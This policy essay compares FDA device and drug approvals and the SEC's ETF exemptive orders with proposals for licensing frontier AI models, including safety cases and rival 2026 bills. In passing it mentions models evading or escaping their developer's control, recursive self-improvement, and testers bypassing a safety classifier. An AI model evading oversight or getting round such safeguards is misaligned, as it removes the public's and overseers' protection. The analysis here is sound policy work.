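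An earlier version of the study, in Stern's 2014 dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 devices in 249 categories. All the devices were submitted between 1977 and 2007 and later approved. Stern compared the first applicant in each category with the first company to apply after that applicant's approval. After adjusting for the company, its experience with the FDA, the medical specialty, the year and any expedited review, Stern found that the first applicant waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval. Only the first applicant had a clear disadvantage, and later applicants showed no significant trend.

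In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought the FDA was about to approve its device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The agency instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

The first applicant could be delayed because the FDA doesn't understand the technology yet or because it hasn't decided what evidence to ask for. To separate these explanations, Stern looked at heart devices that were first in a new category but used familiar technology. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984 and later created new categories for modified designs. First applicants in such categories still waited five to seven months longer, so Stern concludes that new technology explains little of the delay. This evidence is thin because the test includes only eight groups of related devices. The margin of error on the effect of new technology is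 about 11 months in either direction, so the effect could still be large.

More direct evidence that unclear requirements cause delay comes from heart devices. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidance for several kinds, explaining what applications should contain and how it would judge them. Review times then fell by about 6.1 months, or 41%, relative to similar devices without guidance. For stents that release a drug to keep an artery open, the guidance came six years after the first application, when the agency had already approved four products.

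Only 15 applications in this comparison came after the guidance, and the FDA may have chosen categories where reviews were about to speed up anyway. Any later applications still under review when Stern collected the data are also missing, which would make reviews after the guidance look faster than they were. The true effect may well be smaller than six months. Still, publishing criteria after a few decisions takes a regulator little effort compared with the effort each applicant would otherwise spend guessing them.

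### Earlier drugs get faster reviews

Drug reviews show the opposite pattern. Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs that the FDA received between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Using duration analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event, they found that the later a drug entered its market, the longer its review took. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to its expected review time.

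The gap between the first and second drug is much smaller, at just over a week according to Stern, who cites the same study. Stern also repeated the analysis on 693 drugs submitted from 1977 to 2007 and found that each place further back in the order added about 2% to the review time. By the tenth drug for the same disease, this adds up to roughly 20%.

Carpenter and colleagues favor an explanation they call consumer co-optation over capture, in which the FDA protects established companies from competition. Under consumer co-optation, patients push hard for a drug when they have no treatment, and the agency responds. Once a few treatments exist, there is less pressure to hurry. They favor this explanation because the pattern depended heavily on the disease and not on which company applied. A 1992 law that made drug companies pay fees for reviews didn't change the advantage of early drugs,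 which also counts somewhat against capture.

Both studies cover only products that won approval, so they can't show whether first applicants were more likely to fail or give up. Early and late products may also differ in ways the data don't record. For instance, the tenth drug for a disease may have less impressive trial results than the first. But the drug study shows that a regulator can favor early entrants without acting on their behalf, so finding that AI reviews favor early entrants wouldn't by itself prove capture.

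### When going first pays

The two findings fit together in a simple version of Stern's model. The review time of the applicant in place k is

T(k) = a + b × k + D

where a is the basic review time, b is the extra time for each place further back, and D is the time the regulator needs to work out what to ask for. D applies only to the first applicant. The first therefore waits longer than the second if D is greater than b.

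D is small for drugs because the FDA has long had a standard list of what it wants, typically including three phases of clinical trials. The first applicant mostly benefits from the demand for a new treatment. D is large for high-risk devices, which range from pacemakers to breast implants and need very different tests from one another. Stern estimates that D exceeds b by 7.2 months for these devices.

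Being first to market can still be worth a slower review. The first high-risk device in a category had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years. Stern roughly estimates the cost of the extra wait at 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, which a company might gladly accept in exchange for several years without a direct competitor. Yan (2018) found in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling* that the first company in a drug market had a share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers' over their first five years on the market. The lead was smaller when a competitor arrived within two years.

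The wait is harder on companies that are short of money. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up 7% to 17% of first applicants and 14% to 23% of later ones, depending on how financial constraint is defined. The differences are only weakly significant, but they are in the expected direction.

Competitors may even want the first applicant to succeed. In another chapter, Stern examined the votes of 1,545 members of FDA advisory committees at 110 meetings on new products. Members with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The effect came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors. Stern suggests that they were trying to make approval easier for later products from the companies they worked with. Or they may have been enthusiastic about medical technology. The sample was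 too small to settle the question.

Dunmore would have less reason than a device maker to accept a long first review, because AI models don't stay ahead for 3.8 years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and a stronger model eight weeks later. If going first delayed Dunmore by seven months, Pell could have a better model ready by the time Dunmore's reached the market, and could use the requirements Dunmore helped the regulator work out. A regulator could make this fairer by asking Pell to help pay for any of Dunmore's tests that it relies on.

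## Exchange-traded funds, approved one at a time for 27 years

If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the wrong terms for an investment fund, investors may pay slightly more to trade and one fund company may lose business to another, but nobody is injured. The case is still useful because the SEC gave competing companies unequal terms for more than a decade and later explained how that had happened.

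An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money in a portfolio, such as the shares of 500 large companies. The fund's own shares trade on a stock exchange all day at market prices. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires a fund of this kind to buy back any investor's shares on request at the value of the assets behind them. ETF investors usually sell their shares on the exchange instead, so until 2019 each company that wanted to run ETFs first needed an individual exemption from the SEC.

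The SEC approved the first ETF in 1992 and granted more than 300 exemption orders in all, according to its *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019), which explains the rule that replaced most of them. The agency granted about 2.5 a year until 2006 and about 29 a year from 2007. An application typically cost about $100,000, mostly in legal fees. From 2007 the median wait was 213 days, but the slowest tenth of applicants waited more than 669 days.

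From 2000, an order also covered ETFs the same company might launch later. This saved a lot of paperwork, but it meant that a company could open a new fund in 2018 under conditions it had obtained in 2000, while a newcomer had to accept the 2018 conditions.

### Who could choose the basket

The most valuable difference concerned "custom baskets". An ETF sells its shares in large blocks to trading firms, not directly to ordinary investors, usually in exchange for a basket of securities. The firms can also return a block of shares for a basket.

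These exchanges keep the price of an ETF close to the value of its assets. Suppose a bond ETF owns bonds worth $100 per share, but its shares trade at $99. A trading firm buys 50,000 shares for $4.95 million, returns them to the fund and receives bonds worth $5 million. It makes $50,000 before costs, and its purchases push the share price back toward $100.

If the fund owns 1,000 different bonds and the basket must contain some of each, the firm has to sell all 1,000, including some that hardly anyone trades. If that costs $40,000, the firm may wait for a bigger price gap before it trades. With a custom basket, the fund could hand over 100 easily traded bonds of the same total value, and the firm's costs might fall to $10,000. The fund could also keep bonds that would be hard to replace.

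Custom baskets also carry a risk. An ETF depends on its trading firms, which could pressure it to accept securities they don't want or to hand over its best ones when they redeem shares. The remaining investors would then own a worse portfolio.

The SEC's early orders put few explicit limits on baskets. From about 2006, new orders required baskets to match the portfolio in proportion, with a few exceptions that the agency narrowed over time. According to *SEC Passes Landmark ‘ETF Rule’*, the SEC stopped allowing custom baskets in about 2012. The dates probably differ because the agency tightened its terms in stages. It left older orders unchanged, so two companies launching nearly identical bond funds on the same day could have very different freedom to run them.

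The SEC later conceded that these differences "may have created a disadvantage for newer ETFs". The fund company WisdomTree told the SEC that the agency's "piecemeal approach" had led to inconsistent requirements. WisdomTree had a commercial reason to complain, since the SEC cites the company's 2006 order as an example of the tighter terms. Its competitor Invesco had designed its ETFs around the freedom its orders gave it, and said it would oppose losing those orders if a new rule restricted custom baskets.

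There was a good argument for limiting custom baskets and a good argument for allowing them freely, but it's hard to justify applying different rules to similar funds. A trading firm could abuse a custom basket just as easily under an old order as under a new one. The SEC had the legal power to amend old orders and eventually used it in 2019.

### What the freedom was worth

The best evidence comes from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, which surveyed companies to find out which bond ETFs could use custom baskets. According to the SEC's summary, those funds had narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, followed their benchmarks more closely and traded at smaller discounts to the value of their assets. The advantage was greatest when markets were under stress.

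The institute didn't give the SEC the survey responses, so the agency couldn't check them. Companies with old orders may run larger funds, and large ETFs are cheaper to trade anyway. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 0.33% when the SEC counted every ETF equally, but only 0.04% when it weighted them by size. Custom baskets may therefore explain only part of the difference the institute found.

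A trading firm called Bluefin disagreed with the institute and warned that custom baskets could make bond ETFs' prices less stable in a crisis. The SEC replied that funds have good reason to choose baskets that keep prices close to asset values, and that written limits would deal with the remaining risk.

For an individual investor, the sums were small. The average gap for taxable bond ETFs was 0.29%, so buying and then selling $10,000 worth of shares cost about $29. If custom baskets narrowed the gap by a fifth (an invented figure), the investor would save about $6. But for fund companies that compete on cost, a difference of that size across billions of dollars can decide who gets the business.

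The institute could make its comparison only because the SEC had given similar funds different terms. This was in effect an accidental experiment, though not a very good one, because the SEC hadn't assigned the terms at random.

### Why the change took so long

Before 2007, the SEC received only two or three applications a year, so it had little reason to do the work of writing a rule instead of deciding each one individually. Once applications became frequent, it quickly proposed a rule, in March 2008, but never adopted that version. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed the same month, and the financial crisis probably took priority. That could explain a delay of a few years, but not the eleven years it took to adopt a rule.

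The old system was also tolerable for established companies. Those with an order from 2000 or later could launch more ETFs on the same terms without applying again, so most of the cost and delay fell on newcomers. This may have weakened the pressure for a rule, although the established companies didn't oppose one when the SEC proposed it again.

From 2008, the SEC included a clause in new orders that made them expire once a rule took effect. By 2019, about 200 orders contained it. Such a clause is a simple way to stop a temporary approval from becoming permanent, but the SEC introduced it too late to cover the oldest orders, which had better basket terms than the newer ones and no expiry date.

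In June 2018 the SEC tried again, with a proposal that it said would replace "hundreds of individualized exemptive orders with a single rule" (SEC, 2018). It received more than 85 comment letters, most of them supportive, and adopted Rule 6c-11 in September 2019.

### What the rule kept and dropped

| Subject | Individual orders | Rule 6c-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Baskets | Few explicit limits at first; from about 2006, a proportional slice with few exceptions | Custom baskets for every covered fund, under written policies |
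| Portfolio | Full daily disclosure for actively managed funds; many index funds could disclose less | Full daily disclosure for all |
| Estimated value during the day | An update every 15 seconds | No requirement |
| Sales material | An explanation of how ETFs differ from mutual funds | No requirement |
| Website | From 2008, the price, the value of the assets and the difference between them | The same, plus the typical gap between buying and selling prices |

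The SEC extended the most generous basket terms to every covered fund but added safeguards that the early orders lacked. A fund that uses custom baskets must set detailed limits that serve its shareholders and specify the roles of the employees who check each basket. It must also keep a record of every basket for five years so that SEC examiners can look for abuse. Faegre Drinker's *The SEC's New Exchange-Traded Fund Rule* (2019) concludes that extending the terms removed the competitive disadvantage.

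Experience had shown which other conditions mattered. SEC staff checked 150 randomly chosen ETFs and found that all published their full portfolios every day, so the agency could require this of everyone at little cost. But the 15-second estimates weren't reaching the ordinary investors they were meant to inform. Staff found that none of the ten largest ETFs' websites showed them in real time, and that free financial websites that carried them were at least 15 minutes late.

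The evidence for dropping the explanation in sales material was weaker. The SEC thought investors had become familiar with ETFs, but the fund company Eaton Vance replied that many still didn't understand how ETFs differ from mutual funds.

The SEC learned from public comments about a problem it hadn't recognized in 27 years of approving funds one at a time. It had proposed that a fund publish its portfolio each day before accepting orders from trading firms. Fund companies pointed out that firms dealing in Japanese shares place orders just after the US market closes at 4 p.m., so that they can trade in Tokyo that night. Preparing the portfolio for publication takes two to three hours, so the requirement would have prevented these orders. The SEC removed it and kept only the requirement to publish before the next day's trading.

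The rule's direct costs may have exceeded its direct savings. The SEC expected it to save about 29 applicants a year $100,000 each, or $2.9 million. It also estimated that reviewing basket policies would cost up to about $7.2 million a year across the 1,735 ETFs that could use the rule. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes every fund uses custom baskets. Even so, the main benefits had to come from shorter delays, cheaper trading and more competition, which the SEC couldn't estimate in dollars.

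### Which orders survived

The SEC gave funds a year to adjust. On December 23, 2020, it would rescind the parts of earlier orders that let covered ETFs form and operate, according to Willkie's *SEC Adopts Rule Modernizing ETF Regulation* (2019). This applied to all companies, whether their terms were good or bad. The SEC had considered letting companies keep their older orders, but decided that this would preserve the unequal terms.

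It kept individual orders for four kinds of ETF:

- funds set up as trusts with a fixed portfolio, which include some of the oldest and largest ETFs;
- funds that aim to multiply or reverse the daily movement of a market;
- funds that don't publish their full portfolio every day;
- ETFs that are one class of shares in a larger mutual fund.

The rule therefore covered 88% of ETFs, but the others held about 37% of the money.

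Another permission lets other funds buy more of an ETF's shares than the law normally allows. Existing ETFs had this permission in their orders, and the SEC now let new ETFs rely on the same conditions without an order of their own. Stradley Ronon's *Exchange Traded Funds Alert September 2019* (2019) calls this approach unusual. The equivalent for AI would be letting Pell release its model under the terms of Dunmore's approval without applying. This requires published conditions that don't depend on the first applicant's product. The conditions for these ETFs were already much the same in every order.

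### Vanguard's head start with share classes

In 2000 the SEC let the fund company Vanguard offer ETF shares in its existing index mutual funds. Investors in such a fund own the same portfolio, but some hold ordinary mutual fund shares and others hold shares that trade on an exchange. About ten years later, Vanguard asked to do the same with its actively managed funds and the SEC refused, as K&L Gates' *Is the Industry Ready for an ETF Share Class?* recounts.

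In 2019 the SEC explained that when mutual fund investors in this structure withdraw cash, the fund may have to sell securities, and the ETF investors share the trading costs and any taxable gains. The agency therefore kept deciding such applications individually.

Vanguard had told the SEC that the rule didn't need to cover share-class ETFs because few companies were asking for them. It had an obvious interest in saying so. By the end of 2018, these ETFs held $855 billion, a quarter of all US ETF assets, and Vanguard's patent on the structure didn't expire until 2023. But Invesco and State Street also wanted to leave them out of the rule, so the SEC wasn't simply deferring to Vanguard.

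### Dimensional's application becomes the template

In July 2023 Dimensional Fund Advisors applied to add ETF shares to its mutual funds, including actively managed ones. It had launched its first ETFs in November 2020, after Rule 6c-11 took effect, and by September 2025 it had 41 ETFs with more than $225 billion in assets, according to the firm.

Other companies copied Dimensional's application while the SEC was still considering it. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Issues Order Granting Dual Share Class Relief* (2025) reports that more than 80 eventually asked for the same permission, and that Dimensional's amended application became the model for the rest. Law firms also helped spread the terms. Ropes & Gray represented nearly 20 of the applicants, according to its *SEC Issues Notice of Intent to Grant ETF Share Class Relief* (2025).

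On September 29, 2025, the SEC announced that it intended to approve Dimensional's application. Interested parties had 15 days from official publication to request a hearing, according to CIO's *SEC Permits Dimensional to Offer Dual Mutual Fund–ETF Products*. Nobody requested one, and the agency issued the order on November 17, after a delay caused by a government shutdown. Seward & Kissel (2025) describes the order as covering 13 mutual funds.

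The conditions address the problems the SEC described in 2019. The fund's board must decide at the start and every year after that the arrangement serves both groups of investors. The fund must also monitor its cash levels, its trading costs and how it divides taxable gains. The permission expires once a rule on such funds takes effect, as Dechert notes, so Dimensional can't keep better terms than later applicants the way the early ETF companies did.

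One month after Dimensional's order, the SEC announced in a single notice that it intended to approve thirty more firms (Simpson Thacher, *SEC Approves Dual Share Class Structure*, 2026). In June 2026, Fidelity announced ETF shares for three of its mutual funds (Almazora, *Fidelity is boarding the ETF share class express*, 2026).

The SEC had avoided its earlier mistake by giving competitors the same terms at nearly the same time. But the whole industry had to wait 28 months while one company, Dimensional, negotiated those terms with SEC staff. Rivals had little formal say beyond the right to request a hearing, which Dimensional's *ETF Share Classes* says companies rarely use. Their lack of say probably did little harm in this case, because every mutual fund already has a board that can do the required monitoring. It would have mattered more if the first applicant had agreed to something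 that only a large company could provide, such as the computing power that Anthropic promised the US government.

With more than 80 companies seeking nearly identical terms, the SEC now has a strong case for a rule on share classes as well. It has already proposed a rule for interval funds, which buy back investors' shares only at set times. These funds currently need individual orders to offer monthly buybacks, but the proposal of September 30, 2026 would let all of them do so without an order, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Changes to Interval Fund Exemptive Rules* (2026).

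## Proposals for approving frontier AI models one at a time

By the time the SEC announced in a single notice that it would clear thirty more fund companies, it had dealt with exchange-traded funds for more than thirty years and could list what might go wrong with them. Nobody can write such a list for frontier AI. Several researchers therefore proposed in 2024 that developers should do more of the explaining, with each developer arguing that its model is safe enough and a regulator judging the argument.

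### Safety cases instead of precise rules

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

- the scope, which covers the model, its users, its safeguards and any assumptions;
- the objectives, which define "safe enough";
- the arguments that the model meets the objectives;
- the evidence for those arguments, such as test results.

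The reviewer starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, so the developer has to prove that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues prefer this to precise requirements when people understand the systems poorly, safeguards are changing fast and developers know best which methods suit their own models. Other industries had similar reasons for taking this approach. Energy and transport companies used to follow design rules to show that a system was safe, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics said the rules didn't encourage companies to assess safety comprehensively.

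Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

The numbers in a safety case can look more solid than they are. In an illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a model counts as too risky if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is lower, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to rely on assumptions instead, as Boeing did with the 787's batteries. At least the assumptions in a safety case are written down, so others can test them.

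The safety argument in the same sketch is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI can no longer say this about GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, so it has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably. The dispute over Fable 5 suggests this is still true, because the company and the government couldn't agree on how much one bypass mattered.

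Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and the government would urgently build its own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, and a few could be detailed rules from the start. This flexible standard doesn't require models to be approved, but a regulator could use the same principles to decide whether to approve a model.

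Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that more detailed rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. One assumption is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Anthropic probably can. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A small developer like Pell may not be able to pay for a safeguard that officials might never ask for.

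Another assumption is that regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible only if they can check the company's evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Fable's safeguards, so "entirely" is too strong, but outsiders can't use results that the government doesn't share.

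### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The argument for approving models case by case depends on the regulator knowing too little to write a good general rule. That is true of most questions about frontier AI, but not all. A regulator doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to require every developer to report serious incidents within a few days.

It's less clear that a regulator can judge one model well. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of drug reviews, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that approval fits frontier AI poorly, mainly because nobody has properly defined the product, its harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties help to make and use it.

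Defining the approved product is harder for an AI model than for a drug, which stays the same after approval, because the developer keeps training the model and giving it new tools. Buhl and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for some additional training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case. A regulator could define the approved product in the same way, as a model plus a stated margin for improvement.

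The regulator also has to decide which models need approval. *Certified Safe*, which bases its proposal on aircraft certification, would require approval for any model that its developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power. It concedes that this may be a poor way to pick out dangerous models. It also reports that training computation has grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms have improved about as fast. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 6 × 10^24 in two years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it. That may not matter for an ability that every competitor also sells by then, but help with building a biological weapon is dangerous however many companies offer it.

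Carpenter and Ezell's point about the many parties involved matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a condition that binds only Dunmore no longer protects anybody.

The argument also holds only if the regulator reviews few similar models before it learns more. *Certified Safe* counts the small number of models as an advantage of approval, because few companies can afford to train one. But those companies release models often. If each of the six signatories of the September commitment submitted three similar models a year, the regulator would have 18 cases. In the invented example above, a rule cost no more than individual decisions once there were 20 cases. So even with few applicants, a regulator may have only about a year before it should write a rule.

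Models also become outdated quickly. A 30-day review would have taken up more than half of the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If the regulator limits Dunmore's users for three months to study the effects, Dunmore may have submitted a successor before the results are available. The results would then come too late for the decision on the successor, but they would still be useful because developers reuse safeguards.

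*Certified Safe* would deal with some of this by involving the regulator much earlier:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its capabilities will develop and shows that it has agreed safety and security measures in place. It can't start without the regulator's permission.
2. During training, the regulator specifies what the model must meet for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
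3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue.

This approach gives the regulator more time and lets it object before the developer has spent most of its money, which addresses Justice Douglas's concern about reactors. It also covers risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or unauthorized use inside the company. But officials and the developer would write the terms together for months, much as the FAA and Boeing did, while competitors and the public might hear nothing. An outsider should at least see the planned experiments before the developer runs them.

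### Four texts for Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had privately circulated a fourth text. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier and followed it with a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July.

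According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the bills with Anthropic's draft. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no detail.

| Text | Who evaluates | Is approval needed? | Test for stopping a model | Binding safety standards |
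|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, before release | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce can block them | Unacceptable danger | Yes, though most measures start after 18 months |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No, but the government can block a model | – | None |
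| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No, and only a court can block a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None, and Commerce could never set any |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement if the law also specified what developers have to show, which the 2026 reviews did not. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for overseeing them.

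Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. It is the only one of the three congressional bills with a Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

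The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. A company that released a model every eight weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer, could release nine more in that time. Until the other measures start, the regulator's only decisions might be emergency orders, made quickly after something had gone wrong. Schauer expected vivid cases like these to lead to bad general rules, so the regulator should avoid basing its first standards mainly on them.

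The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. The form of the limit would greatly affect competition. Suppose that Dunmore's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and Pell's scores 80, and that neither may improve by more than 20% a year. If both improve by the full 20%, the scores a year later are 120 and 96, and Dunmore's lead has grown from 20 points to 24. A single maximum score for all developers would let Pell catch up.

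The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three congressional bills. It adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors. The July version, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, scaled duties to a developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report incidents and publish certain information. Only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. That would spare a small company like Pell most of the fixed costs, which usually keep newcomers out.

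### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal court to ban a model. Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market.

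Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July FRONTIER text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", not imminent. A model that could help someone build a weapon over eight months might meet that definition without posing an imminent risk.

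A threshold based on the size of the harm also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Commerce couldn't block a model with a 90% chance of causing $900 million in damage, an expected cost of $810 million, but it might be able to block one with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, an expected cost of only $20 million, if the court considered the damage foreseeable and imminent.

The draft would probably have prevented the shutdown of June 2026. Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, but the public evidence suggested that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic would also have had a judge hear both sides and, normally, issue a public ruling with reasons, which it didn't get in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic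 than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after June, but a law also has to work for less careful developers.

The evaluators are a bigger weakness. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who finds too many problems may not get the next contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The regulator could prevent much of this by assigning evaluators to developers and collecting the fees itself. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft wouldn't depend on a company for business, though people who work inside a company for years may still come to share its views.

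Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stan reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Letting states set stricter rules gives the public some protection if developers capture the federal regulator, but it makes requirements less consistent.

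Hashim and colleagues do not mention any requirement in the bills to publish the reasons for individual decisions, or any deadline for turning those decisions into rules. A licensing law that lacked both could repeat the main faults of the June clearance and give them firmer legal authority.

### The case against any prior approval

Some people object to any approval requirement. Londoño of the Cato Institute, for example, criticized both the FDA's drug approvals and the June clearance. Opponents can point out that approval delays every model, including harmless ones.

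The strength of this objection depends on the numbers. In the earlier release example, an unsafe model caused 30 units of harm and the delay from a trial caused a loss of 1 unit. If the trial catches every unsafe model, it is worthwhile when more than about 3% of models are unsafe. If it catches only half of them, the threshold rises to about 7%. But if the regulator can withdraw a hosted model after only 3 units of harm, even a trial that catches every unsafe model is worthwhile only when more than a third of models are unsafe.

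Opponents of case-by-case approval therefore have a fairly good argument when a model stays on the developer's computers, and a much worse one when its weights are released. Congress could require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and rely on a power to block other models. This would put the heavier burden on open developers, who are often smaller, and it wouldn't stop foreign ones. It also assumes officials could shut down a hosted model before it did much harm. They might not manage that if the model helped criminals attack hospitals within hours of its release, or if it escaped its developer's control.

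### Dunmore's application with safeguards against lock-in

If Congress does require approval, it can make the first decision less likely to bind later applicants. Suppose Dunmore applies to release its flaw-finding model, and five similar models, including Pell's, will follow. As before, a full review costs $4 million and a review that relies on an earlier decision costs $1 million. All figures in this example are invented.

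| Safeguard | Worry it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside challengers | Capture | $0.6 million and two weeks per case |
| Published reasons | Inconsistency and capture | $0.2 million per case |
| No precedential force for the first three decisions | Dunmore's terms binding Pell | $3 million extra for each of the second and third reviews |
| Approval expires after a year | Temporary terms becoming permanent | $0.6 million per renewal |
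| Power to reopen | Early mistakes | Little until the regulator uses it, but customers face uncertainty |
| Duty to propose a rule after six similar cases | Endless discretion | $20 million |

Dunmore submits a safety case, arguing that for three months only vetted security firms will use the model, and that a classifier will block requests for help with attacks. The regulator runs its first tests, then publishes a summary and takes comments for two weeks. It could save time by asking for comments on the first day, but outsiders would have no results to criticize. Outsiders missed the weakness in Boeing's battery tests for that reason.

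A group of hospitals notices that all the tests involve banking software. The regulator has hired two independent testers, who can see Dunmore's confidential data, and asks them to investigate. They find that the classifier blocks 99% of attacks on banks but only 90% of attacks on hospital equipment, so Dunmore retrains it. Pell could use the comment period to delay its rival, but a fixed deadline limits how long the delay can last.

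The regulator approves the model and publishes the facts behind each condition. For example, it requires vetting because Dunmore's model finds flaws much faster than anything else on sale. It puts the details of how testers got past the classifier in a confidential annex. When Pell applies for approval of a weaker model, it can show that the reason for vetting doesn't hold.

Because the first three decisions have no precedential force, officials can't require vetting of Pell just because Dunmore accepted it. They have to review Pell's model in full and justify every condition again. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because agencies are legally expected to treat like cases alike and officials will remember what they decided last time. Its main effect is that officials have to argue for a condition, instead of Pell having to argue against it.

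For the first three cases, neither side should be able to rely on an earlier outcome. If Congress let Pell cite Dunmore's approval while ignoring Dunmore's conditions, as might seem fair to newcomers, every applicant would cite the most lenient earlier decision. The standard could then weaken a little each time, as it did along the hip implant's chain of predicates.

Dunmore's approval expires after a year, or earlier if a rule takes effect. Such an expiry date would ruin a reactor's owner, but Dunmore will probably have replaced its model by then. For the same reason, an expiry date that applies only to the model achieves little. Terms like Anthropic's June commitments, which also cover future models, can outlast any single approval. The regulator should make the conditions expire too, so that Dunmore's next model gets new ones.

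The regulator can reopen the decision earlier if, say, a new bypass gives ordinary users the restricted abilities. Dunmore can also request this, for instance to end the vetting once similar tools are widely available. The approval should list these triggers, because officials could use a vague trigger, like the one in Commerce's letter to Anthropic, as a threat. Reopening is useless once a developer has published the weights, so the regulator should allow publication only after the model has run on the developer's own computers for some time.

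After six similar decisions, the regulator has a year to propose a rule or explain publicly why it still can't. If its knowledge has improved as much as in the earlier example, a rule saves $5 million on each later case and recovers its cost after four more cases. Congress shouldn't force the regulator to adopt a rule by then, because the Atomic Energy Commission finished its rule on emergency cooling about five years before the first major nuclear test. An outside panel should decide which cases count as similar, because the regulator could otherwise avoid the duty by describing every model as unique.

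The safeguards other than the rule cost $12 million over the six cases if two developers renew their approvals. In the earlier example, copying a mistake into five later decisions cost $4 million each time, or $20 million in total. Even if the safeguards prevented every repetition, they would be worth their cost only if the chance of a mistake in Dunmore's case was above 60%. If each repetition costs $40 million, as it easily could when the mistake lets criminals into hospital systems, the chance needs to be above only 6%. A regulator should use the full set of safeguards for models that could do serious damage and a lighter process for the others.
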